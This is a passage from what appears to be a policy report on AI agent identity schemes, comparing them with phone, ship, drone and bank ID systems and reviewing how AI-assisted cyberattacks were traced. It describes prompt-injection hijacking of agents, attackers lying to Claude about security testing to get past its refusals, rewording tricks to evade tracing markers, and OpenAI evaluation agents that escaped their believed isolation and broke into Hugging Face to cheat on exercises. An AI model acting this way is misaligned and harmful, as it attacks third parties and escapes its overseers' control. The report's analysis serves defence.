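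Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents their own identities, which is hard to reconcile with Michal's announcement in June. She said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. She also pointed out that people already give agents their credit card details to buy flights, so the risk exists whether or not the state acts.

The State Chancellery had approved the draft by the October deadline, but no ministry had. The cabinet still approved a bill on 12 November, as an amendment to the Public Information Act (Teige, 2026, *Estonia’s Code for AI*). According to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости (2026, *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*), the bill aims to distinguish a person's actions from their agent's and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and connected to a specific person.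 Supporters called the plan bold, and critics called it a PR stunt.

The code could plausibly connect agents' actions to people, at least for those who register and whose agents use it. It can't make the actions safe or controllable unless services can also authenticate the agent and check its permissions. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is working on this in a separate project. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes the project as preparing rules and technical foundations for public services to verify agents' authority and trace their actions.

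### Identity is not intent

Even if Estonia or anyone else solved the authentication problem completely, an ID would only show whose agent was making a request, not whether the request was legitimate. Reyzelman's *Intent, Not Identity* (2026) makes this objection to the web's new identity layer.

A hijacked agent can still pass identity checks. If an attacker plants an instruction on a web page and a customer's ticket-buying agent obeys it, the agent still has its own key, its registered code and a genuine signature from its operator. It would probably also pass a check that it is running its registered program, because the attacker changed only what it read. Accidents can look the same to the system receiving the request, which detects only a valid credential. For example, ZITADEL's *AI agents don’t need to break in* notes that an agent may lose track of a user's instruction to check with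 them first.

The checks on permissions and actions catch some of what an identity check misses. The table applies them to the train ticket.

| What the agent tries to do | Operator's signature | Customer's permission | Rail company's own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a £62 ticket to Leeds, as instructed | Passes | Passes | Pass |
| Buy £900 of gift cards after a hijacking | Passes | Fails | A spending cap would also stop it |
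| Buy a £75 ticket to the wrong city after a hijacking | Passes | Fails only if the permission names the destination | A fresh confirmation might catch it |
| Buy gift cards through the customer's own browser | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | The only protection left |

The objection holds for identity alone but is weaker against an ID that comes with permissions, because a permission is a rough written record of what the customer wanted. The more exact the permission, the less a hijacker can do with the agent. But customers use agents to avoid working out every detail, and many will grant permissions that are far too broad. Permissions also don't help when the customer is the criminal, since a scammer's agent does what the scammer allowed.

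Blocking and revocation don't require anyone to know the agent's intent. It is enough that the agent has done harm and that services recognise it next time. Suppose a fraudster pays *c* for each usable ID, takes *g* from each victim, and reaches *n* victims before services block the ID. The profit from each ID is

*n* × *g* − *c*.

If an ID costs $200 and each victim loses $50, a fraudster who reaches 100 victims makes $4,800. If services block the ID after 10 victims, the profit falls to $300, and if they block it after three, the fraudster loses $50. As these illustrative numbers show, blocking can make fraud unprofitable without stopping the first theft or catching anyone. For this to work, services have to block IDs quickly, and new IDs have to be expensive or hard to get. If IDs are free, the fraudster makes money however quickly services block them.

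This works because small frauds have to be repeated to pay. A catastrophic attack may need to succeed only once.

A user can easily replace a blocked instance. Chan and colleagues point out that the user can copy the old instance's inputs into a new one by hand, and the new ID will then have no link to the old one. To stop repeat offenders, services would have to block the person or company behind the agents. Estonia's plan has an advantage here, because someone limited to one code can't discard it and register another. Owners could still lend their IDs, though Chan and colleagues expect them to hesitate because a borrower could permanently damage the ID's reputation.

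But blocking a person is harsher than blocking a program. Someone whose agent was hijacked might lose access to banks and shops because of what the attacker did. Chan and colleagues warn that people who are falsely accused may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. They say investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence, and everyone who relies on an ID should be able to see when someone has compromised it.

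IDs could create new consumer harms. Businesses could track an agent by its ID, much as advertisers track people across websites with cookies, and learn what its user likes to buy. They could then try to steer the agent towards their own products. Pairwise identifiers, which give an agent a different ID for each business, would make this harder, but a business could still build a profile from its own dealings with the agent.

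## How well have ID schemes for phones, ships, drones and bank customers worked against evaders?

Advocates of agent IDs often argue from existing identification schemes. Chan and colleagues cite aircraft tail numbers, the certificates that authenticate websites and the serial numbers on consumer goods, and Hadfield and colleagues cite the licence plate. But airlines and manufacturers rarely have a reason to hide, so their schemes are a poor guide to how evaders behave. Governments' attempts to identify phone scammers, illegal fishing fleets, reckless drone pilots and money launderers offer better evidence, and researchers have measured some of the results.

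### Phone calls

Scammers in the United States used to be able to "spoof" almost any number, making a call appear to come from a bank or a neighbour. STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating caller ID, is meant to prevent this. The phone company that puts a call on the network signs it with a digital certificate and adds a grade. An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right, and a C means it can't vouch for either. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the grade to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, compare the signature to a postmark because it shows where a call entered the network, not who made it.

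Robocallers, who make automated calls in bulk, soon learned to get signatures. Prasad and colleagues collected calls to "honeypots", sets of phone numbers that nobody uses, so almost every call to them is unsolicited. Commsrisk's *Academics Find Reduction in US Robocalls but Spammers Have Adapted to STIR/SHAKEN* quotes their figures for a honeypot that opened in 2024: 44.3% of its calls had an A grade, and only 18.4% had no signature. By comparison, only 44.4% of calls in general reached phone companies with a signature, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, monthly data from the software vendor TransNexus. The comparison is rough, because older networks strip signatures out and the two sources may differ in how many of their calls cross those networks, but it gives no sign that robocallers avoid signatures.

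The grades carry some information about which calls are robocalls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 1.6% of A-grade calls were robocalls, against 7.8% of C-grade calls. On these figures, blocking every C-grade call would stop about 45% of signed robocalls, but 92% of the blocked calls would not be robocalls. A website that turned away every agent with a weak ID could face the same problem if most of those agents were harmless.

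Much of the trouble comes from the companies that sign the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, proposed stricter rules in May 2026. Its *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) cites an industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls carry an A grade. It also quotes a complaint that phone companies earn money from the volume of calls they carry, whether or not the callers are honest. In one analysis it cites, 25 of the more than 10,000 companies in the FCC's database accounted for 80% of illegal calls. In another example of the careless-registry problem, companies kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco even after repeated traces had led back to it. Removing one bad company may not help for long. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) notes that investigators came across 275 new internet phone providers in 2024, and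 that such companies are easy to set up.

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a local political operative who was not involved. Lingo Telecom had wrongly given 3,978 of these calls an A grade, relying on its customer's general assurance that it would use only numbers it had a right to use. After the primary, investigators found the man responsible, Steve Kramer, and the FCC fined him $6 million that September. By December he still hadn't paid, and the FCC referred the matter to the Justice Department.

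STIR/SHAKEN has probably made spoofing harder, but robocallers still use the network. Complaints to the FCC about spoofing, which the system targets, fell from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024. Robocall complaints fell by about a third between 2021 and 2023 but rose again in 2024, and so did complaints about unwanted sales calls. Prasad and colleagues put the long-term decline in robocalls at 25% to 50% and could not attribute it to any single cause.

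Tracing and punishing callers had a clearer effect on the few it reached. To trace a call, an industry group asks each phone company in the chain which company passed it the call, until it reaches the source or a dead end. Signatures can help but are not necessary. Prasad and colleagues found that about 99% of the robocall campaigns the Federal Trade Commission had pursued in this way stopped after enforcement. The few that continued had spread their calls over as many as ten phone companies. However, enforcement came an average of 387 days after a campaign's first observed call, and these campaigns made up only 5.5% of the robocalls in the study. The 99% figure may also be too high. The study defines a campaign as a set of calls playing the same recording, so a caller who came back with a new recording might count as having stopped.

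### Ships

Large ships carry transponders for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcast the ship's identity, position and course by radio. AIS was originally meant to prevent collisions, and captains may switch it off if broadcasting would endanger the ship, for example near pirates. Some switch it off to hide. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) found more than 55,000 suspected cases of fishing vessels deliberately switching off AIS far from shore between 2017 and 2019. This hid up to 6% of the activity of fishing vessels that used AIS. Some of the captains were probably hiding a good fishing ground from competitors, which is not a crime.

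The study could count only vessels that had been broadcasting and then stopped. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for the others in satellite images, including radar images, which show ships whether or not they broadcast. They found that 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. For transport and energy vessels, 21% to 30% of activity was missing. Most of the untracked fishing vessels may be breaking no rule, because countries can decide whether their fishing vessels must carry AIS.

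The satellite work is also the best evidence that an ID scheme can help against those who refuse to take part. Analysts compare the ships in an image with the ships that were broadcasting at the time. If nearly every honest ship in the area broadcasts, they can set those aside and look closely at the few that remain. The evader's silence then attracts attention, and the analysts owe this to the honest ships' transponders. Where three quarters of fishing vessels are silent, an untracked vessel is nothing unusual. (How common IDs must be before a missing one means much is a matter of probability, and it bears on whether to build such a scheme early.)

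To stop evaders, a government must also be able and willing to act. *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park et al., 2020) used satellites to identify more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing illegally in North Korean waters in 2017, and more than 700 in 2018, but stopping them depended on China and North Korea. The United States did act against the oil tanker *Skipper*, which its forces seized in December 2025. The ship's transponder had placed it off Guyana while satellite images showed it in Venezuela. The false signal didn't prevent the seizure, though it wasn't the only reason to watch the ship, which the United States had sanctioned in 2022.

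### Drones

Remote ID, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a "digital license plate", makes most drones broadcast an identifier and their location over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The broadcast does not include the owner's name, but the authorities can look the drone up in the FAA's registration records. Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect* lists several exceptions, including recreational drones under 0.55 pounds, and says the FAA can waive the rule for home-built drones. An evader could presumably build a drone that doesn't broadcast, without seeking a waiver.

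At first, even drone owners who wanted to comply with Remote ID could fail. ASDNews (2024) reported that SkySafe, a company that sells drone tracking, tested drones from seven manufacturers around the March 2024 deadline and judged some non-compliant, including drones from EXO and Yuneec. SkySafe couldn't detect any broadcast from one EXO drone that was supposed to have built-in Remote ID. Police that spring therefore couldn't assume that a pilot was hiding just because a drone broadcast no ID.

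Many drone pilots who broadcast Remote ID break other rules. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that a study for the FAA collected 4.6 million data points from more than 6,000 flights. *FAA Study Led by Embry-Riddle Warns of Drone Flights above 400 Feet* (AIAA, 2025) reports that small drones near 43 airports and heliports often flew above the 400-foot limit, where they could collide with aircraft. These pilots were presumably careless or didn't expect anyone to check, since someone planning to break the law would do better to switch the signal off. Remote ID is useful for careless pilots because the authorities can find and warn them. But the sensors picked up only drones that broadcast, so the study can't show how many pilots evade the system or whether evaders do more harm.

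The authorities were slow to use the signals. The GAO's *Drones* (2024), a review by the federal government's auditors, found that local police forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. This gap was serious because, according to GAO, finding the operator is one of the biggest challenges for police who respond to an unauthorised drone. Police may also be unable to stop a drone they find in the air. Another GAO report noted that local police would probably be the first to respond to a malicious drone near an airport, but that only some federal agencies had the authority to use counter-drone technology, and only in certain situations.

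### Bank customers

Know-your-customer rules require a bank to verify its customers' identities and, if a customer is a company, to find out which people own it. The bank then monitors the account and reports suspicious transactions to the authorities. This is the oldest and best-funded of the four schemes, but it has worked poorly against determined criminals. *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, a 2011 report by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, estimated that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%.

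That figure leaves out deterrence. The checks may stop some people from ever trying to launder money, and they force others to pay professionals to do it, which makes crime less profitable. The 0.2% shows that laundered money seldom gets caught, but it doesn't show that the checks are useless, because nobody knows how much laundering there would be without them.

Evaders can get round a bank's checks by giving it a genuine ID that belongs to somebody else. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a criminal could get a company to hide behind. They emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, posing as various customers, some with the profile of a corrupt official or a terrorist financier. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens were stricter than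 firms in rich countries such as the United States. A bank may therefore check the new company's papers properly and still not learn who controls it.

Other criminals rely on a careless bank. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024, the Justice Department described a network that had moved more than $470 million through the bank, much of it as cash paid into other people's accounts. The launderers had given bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Agent registries would need protection against both methods, since an operator could register agents through a shell company or bribe someone at the registry.

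### How long the schemes took to build

None of the four schemes came into wide use quickly, and a legal deadline was seldom the end of the work.

| Scheme | Rule adopted | Deadline | Progress since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed phone calls (US) | 2020 | June 2021, with extensions to June 2022 or June 2023 for many small companies | 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026 |
| Ship transponders | 2000 | End of 2004 for most large ships | Most industrial fishing vessels still untracked in 2017–2021 |
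| Drone Remote ID (US) | January 2021 | September 2023, enforced from March 2024 | Tool for looking up registrations documented in January 2026 |
| Bank customer checks | International standard in 1990 | Set by each country; October 2003 for US banks | 76% of countries had satisfactory laws by 2022 |

The phone figure is the most useful for judging agent IDs because it measures how often the ID arrives. The industry set up STIR/SHAKEN and its governing body, STI-GA (2026), by 2018, so signatures took about eight years to reach a little over half of calls. TNS (2026), another vendor, found signatures on about 85% of traffic between the seven largest carriers but only about 20% for smaller ones. Old equipment explains some of the gap, but TransNexus also suspects that some companies route calls over old networks to remove their own signatures.

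Drones began broadcasting their IDs before police had the tools to use the broadcasts. The FAA demonstrated a lookup tool to police at a conference in March 2026, two years after enforcement began. The Department of Homeland Security planned to finish its own app for police by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open. The Justice Department opted out of the FAA's system and has no direct access to the data.

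The bank figure measures whether countries have the required laws, not how well those laws work. It comes from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets the standards. In 2022, more than thirty years after the first standard, the Task Force also judged that only 9% of countries were effective at establishing who really owns companies, though most had rules requiring it.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

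Ships and drones are physical objects, there are relatively few of them, and nobody can copy one in seconds, as operators can with agents. A satellite can photograph a ship that isn't broadcasting its identity, and the ship will still be in roughly the same place an hour later. An agent shows up only in the records of the computers it uses, where it may look like a person or an ordinary program. The success of satellites in finding unidentified ships is therefore encouraging for agent IDs only if someone has an independent way to detect agents that show no ID.

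Phone calls are a closer match for AI agents than ships or drones are, because they are digital and cheap, and a company that signs them may profit from dishonest customers. Bank customer checks are also relevant, because a shell company, like an agent, is easy to create and can shield a criminal from investigators. On this evidence, an ID scheme for agents would bring in most large, respectable companies within a few years, but determined evaders would get valid IDs from careless issuers or use older services that don't require them.

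But agents could be easier to control than phone calls in one respect. Phone companies can't drop every unsigned call, because that would cut off almost half of all calls, most of them legitimate. A bank or a company that rents out computing power gets far fewer requests and could refuse the riskiest ones unless the customer proves who they are.

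## Can the people behind large AI-driven attacks be traced, with or without IDs?

In two of the best-documented cases of people using AI agents for large cyberattacks, investigators had no agent IDs. In one, the model provider itself noticed the attackers, and in the other, the attacker's conversations with the AI were publicly readable.

### The espionage campaign and the Mexican breach

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic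 investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the company connected the accounts to China. Check Point Research (2026), part of a security company, notes that only Anthropic's own monitoring detected the activity. Independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it included no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. The attribution may well be right, since Anthropic had the attackers' accounts and instructions, but Anthropic is the only source for it.

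The second attack ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Check Point Research reports that a single operator compromised nine Mexican government agencies, although Live Science describes a small group. The attacker relied on Claude and turned to OpenAI's models when Claude got stuck. According to Claims Journal (2026), the stolen material included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Among the reported victims, the national electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied having one.

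Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the Mexican attack while testing new ways to watch hackers online. It found publicly available evidence of several attacks, including long conversations with Claude about the Mexican systems. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, and so did OpenAI. Gambit didn't name a culprit, but said it didn't think a foreign government was involved.

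Two other security companies found related activity through similar mistakes by the attackers. CloudSEK found an open directory on one of the attackers' servers. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, tracked the servers into June 2026 and found the page the attackers used to consult AI models. ThreatCluster's *Operation Escaneo Targets Latin American Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the activity with medium confidence to a group called MexicanMafia, but not to a named person. Unit 42 considers such mistakes the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers. A careful attacker would presumably make fewer of them.

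### What an ID would have added

An ID shown to the victims would probably have added nothing, because someone breaking into a network gets in without the owner's permission. The espionage group had also built its own software around Claude, and could have removed any identifier before its traffic reached a target. Anthropic didn't need an agent ID to find the accounts either, since it already had records of who was using Claude. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, found through automated safeguards and its own investigators. That count excludes any accounts it missed, and in the Mexican case it acted after a tip from outside the company.

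An identity check at the provider might have done more. In both cases the attackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. The claim worked in the espionage case, where they said they worked for security companies. In the Mexican case, Claude resisted some instructions, and the attacker had to find another way past its safeguards. If Anthropic had required proof before allowing this kind of work, the lie would have been harder to tell. Verifying customers would also have made it easier to see which accounts belonged together, so Anthropic might have found them in less than ten days. But a state could set up a plausible security company, and a criminal could buy a shell company or steal a real employee's login.

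In Mexico, the most important thing missing was a link between two sets of records. The agencies may have had traces of an intruder, and the AI companies had the intruder's accounts, but apparently nobody linked them until Gambit found the conversations. An agent ID would link such records only if the attacker left it in place.

### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace an agent to an account without giving agents IDs. An agent that runs on a provider's model has to send the provider much of what it reads, and the provider logs this against an account. An authority that the provider trusts, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, can therefore put distinctive content, which the paper calls a "canary", where the agent will read it, and then ask the provider whose account received it. Watermarks in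 an AI's writing, by contrast, can show which model wrote a text but not whose account it came from.

Suppose a scammer's agent is chatting with hundreds of people, and one of them reports it. The authority takes over that person's side of the chat and sends replies containing a marker. It records when the agent read them and gives each provider the marker and a short time window, with some allowance for delays and inaccurate clocks. Each provider searches the sessions active in that window and ranks the matches. The provider can then warn or suspend the customer, or hand over the customer's details under legal process. The authority never sees other customers' conversations.

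An agent that breaks into networks is harder to mark, because the authority can't just send it a message. The authority has to predict where the agent will go next and plant markers there, with a trigger that records when something reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the agent goes untraced, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else. Organisations with sensitive networks could presumably leave markers in place permanently.

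The simplest marker is an exact string, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. A match is almost certainly correct, because nobody else would have sent that code to a model. This is enough to trace a careless operator, but an attacker can hide by using a program between the agent and the provider to reword everything the agent reads, which may remove the code.

Rewording is less of a problem for a marker based on meaning, which is a property of the content such as a caller's anger, the topic of a conversation or the layout of a web page. The provider uses a classifier to estimate whether each session has the property. One property isn't enough, because many innocent sessions also involve angry callers. The authority therefore lists *n* properties, secretly picks *k* of them at random, and works all *k* into what the agent reads. The provider then looks for those *k* in each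 session and reports a match if it finds at least *m*.

Five properties can be chosen from a list of 30 in 142,506 ways. Requiring all five to appear would make false matches rare, but a true match would be missed if the classifier overlooked one property or the agent's software cut it out. If, for illustration, each property appeared independently in 20% of ordinary sessions, about 5.8% of those sessions would contain at least three of the five, 0.7% at least four, and 0.03% all five. Real properties aren't independent (an angry caller is more likely to complain about a refund), so the provider would have to measure these rates.

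Chocron and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the full list and the matching rule, but not which properties the authority picked. To avoid a match, the attacker has to remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the chosen properties. If the attacker removes *s* properties from everything the agent reads, the chance of escaping is

Σ C(*s*, *i*) × C(*n* − *s*, *k* − *i*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the sum runs from *i* = *k* − *m* + 1 to the smaller of *k* and *s*. With 30 properties, five chosen and three needed for a match, an attacker who removes ten has a 19% chance of escaping, and one who removes 15 has a 50% chance. Certainty requires removing 28. The authority also picks properties that the agent needs for its task, so that an attacker who strips them out ends up with a worse agent.

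### How well the markers worked

Chocron and colleagues tested markers on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. When the operator wasn't hiding, a search for exact strings found every reference code in the conversations and every code planted in the exercises. Some codes on web pages never reached the model, because agents often use software to condense a page first. When that software was a language model, visible codes still got through more than 60% of the time in the reported results.

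For the meaning-based markers, the conversation test used 200,000 synthetic chats of twelve messages each, with about 180,000 left unmarked for comparison. The web test used 10,000 real pages for marking and about 200,000 unmarked ones. In the third test, an agent built on a small open model attempted 15 purpose-made hacking exercises, and the false-match rate was measured on only 150 unmarked sessions. The table gives the results when the authority chose five properties.

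| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Detected, no evasion | Detected after general rewording | Detected after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The attacker either paraphrased everything without knowing the list of properties (general rewording) or knew the list and changed every listed property it found (targeted rewriting). Rewriting worked poorly on web pages because they repeat their purpose in menus, headings and text. A short chat may show a property only once, so a single rewrite can remove it.

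Choosing more properties makes detection harder to evade. With nine in each conversation, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. The rewriting also made the messages more than twice as long and lost 28% of the names and other named items and 27% of the numbers, which a scammer would probably need. In hacking exercises with six properties, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. Both tests used more properties than the tests in the table, so they don't show how much an attacker would lose by reducing detection in conversations to 19.2%.

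An attacker who knows the rule could also discard anything that contains too many of the listed properties, but this would include ordinary material. In tests with stricter matching rules, this attacker had to discard 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of hacking sessions. That would badly hurt an operation that depends on volume, such as a scam, but a patient spy with one important target might accept it.

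The real detection rates could be lower. The conversations were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier for the classifier to detect. Chocron and colleagues didn't compare samples of equal length.

False matches would be a bigger problem at a large provider. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches. Requiring six of nine properties would reduce that to about 20, but the search would then miss about a fifth of marked conversations. The authority could instead mark the agent's reading a second time, with newly chosen properties. If the errors were independent and the same accounts were active both times, only about two innocent accounts would match twice, and the search would catch the agent both times in about 93% of cases.

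Repeated marking could work well against a scam that goes on for weeks, but it might be too slow for an intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a breach of a software company in which attackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, went from first access to bulk theft in hours.

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payments and legal process, but argue that agents will cause far too many incidents to investigate this way. That is a good reason to use markers against ordinary misuse. A catastrophic attack would get a full investigation anyway, so markers would mainly speed up the investigation, provided someone had set up the arrangement with the providers beforehand.

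### Missing logs and borrowed accounts

The markers work only if the provider stores what the agent sent it, so a search would find nothing from customers with no-storage agreements. A short-lived cache would solve this, and Chocron and colleagues suggest one for the classifier's inputs, but customers who pay for privacy might object. The provider also has to be honest and willing to help. An attacker could choose a provider in a country that ignores the authority's requests, or a small company that rents out access to open models and hasn't joined the scheme.

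When an attacker uses a stolen account, even a correct match may lead to the wrong person. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys. The attacker's requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In these cases a marker would have led to the victim of the theft. The provider could still have revoked the key and read the attacker's instructions in the log, so stopping the attack would have been easier than identifying the attacker.

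Some accounts are false from the start. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training other models. Anthropic also accused two other Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. If one of those customers had been running a harmful agent, investigators would have found the forwarding company's account in Anthropic's logs and needed that company's own records to identify the customer.

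Even without an ID scheme, a provider can sometimes learn more about its users than most of the proposed agent registries would record. Anthropic traced one espionage operation, which targeted about fifty organisations, to Chinese-speaking operators probably living in Changsha. It identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and found that one had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing at another.

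Identity checks would help most when someone opens an account. They could make fraudulent accounts more expensive and give investigators a name to go with a match. They wouldn't help with a stolen key, because it already belongs to a genuine customer.

### Attackers who run their own models

Provider logs don't help trace an attacker who self-hosts an open-weight model (one that its developer has published for anyone to run), so Chocron and colleagues exclude such cases from their scheme. An agent ID doesn't help either, because the attacker can leave it out here too.

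How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best downloadable model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. These organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

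The gap of about six months is much shorter than the time since the two attacks. In AISI's longer cyber exercises, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, two months after the espionage campaign. So since about June 2026, a well-resourced group could probably have run a similar campaign on its own machines, with no provider to notice it or ban its accounts. The group would have needed powerful hardware and more technical work, and some of its targets may have improved their defences by then.

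If the gap stays at about six months, attacks that need each new level of capability will be traceable through providers for about that long, until attackers can get it elsewhere. Defenders could use that time to find and fix weaknesses. Some attackers will also keep using hosted models because they want the best one available. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But an attacker who has a good enough model and strongly wants to hide has little reason to use a provider. Investigators would then depend on payments, network records and the kind of carelessness that exposed the attackers in Mexico.

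### Identified but not punished

Even when investigators identify an attacker, it may be impossible to punish them. After the espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic banned accounts, notified the authorities and improved its detection systems, but its report mentions no arrests. It also banned accounts and added monitoring in response to the group that included the Chinese undergraduates. In another case, it linked a Russian-speaking operator to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. A government that sponsors hackers is unlikely to hand them over to the countries they attacked.

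Criminals without a state behind them are easier to reach, but reaching them can take a long time. In November 2025, Krebs on Security publicly identified a teenager in Jordan as a suspected member of the ShinyHunters circle, according to its article *ShinyHunters Extorted Boeing Spin-off Prior to Arrests* (2026). Reports that Jordan had detained him did not come until October 2026. According to Krebs on Security, he had taken over the ShinyHunters name in September, and the group was extorting a former Boeing business when he was detained. He is now reportedly helping the FBI identify other members.

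Banning an account is much quicker and doesn't require the attacker's name, but the attacker can open or steal another one. After Anthropic and OpenAI banned the accounts that Gambit reported, Unit 42 saw the related Mexican activity continue in April and June 2026, still with help from commercial AI models. If these were the same people, the bans at most slowed them down.

The threat of retaliation may deter a state more than the threat of prison. Retaliation requires enough evidence to show which government was responsible, preferably evidence that allies can check, but it doesn't require the name of the individual attacker. A provider's logs could supply some of this evidence if the provider were willing to share them. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure would probably not have been enough, because it left out the technical indicators and didn't convince all independent researchers.

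## What did the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 show about tracing rogue agents?

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had chosen the target, unlike in the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems by themselves from start to finish. The agents showed no ID, and it took nine days for anyone to work out whose they were.

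### From intrusion to identification

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing this and believed it had cut the agents off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got online on 8 July and guessed that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them cheat on the exercises. They broke in with the help of login credentials that Hugging Face's users had left exposed on the web.

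For most of the next nine days, the two companies investigated separately.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside its systems | Doesn't know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it | Learns of the intrusion |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI, which is one of its customers | Asks whether the intruder reached OpenAI's data |
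| 19 July | Still doesn't know whose agents they were | Gets an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | Confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and calls Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company could tell from more than 17,000 recorded events that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whether the attacker had used a provider's model or a self-hosted one. It reported the attack to the police as it would any other break-in.

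On 20 July, three matches linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's responders had found Hugging Face credentials in an account at another company, which the agents had used to store files. When OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. That match alone showed only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, since anyone can find a credential exposed on the web. But Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account, and its records contained the hostname (the network name) of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, finds it ironic that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility by asking for credentials to be revoked and learning that they already had been.

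Luck played a part in tracing the intrusion, because the alert on 19 July concerned a different model, which was attacking OpenAI's infrastructure in a separate test and had no role in the Hugging Face intrusion. If that test hadn't set off an alert, OpenAI would have had less reason to look. Hugging Face might still have identified the source by itself, since it had the hostname, but by 20 July it hadn't publicly named anyone.

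The trace also came far too late to stop the intrusion, which lasted about two days. Hugging Face removed the intruder from its systems without knowing who it was, and many of the agents' runs had ended by 12 July for reasons unrelated to the trace.

### Warnings that OpenAI had already traced

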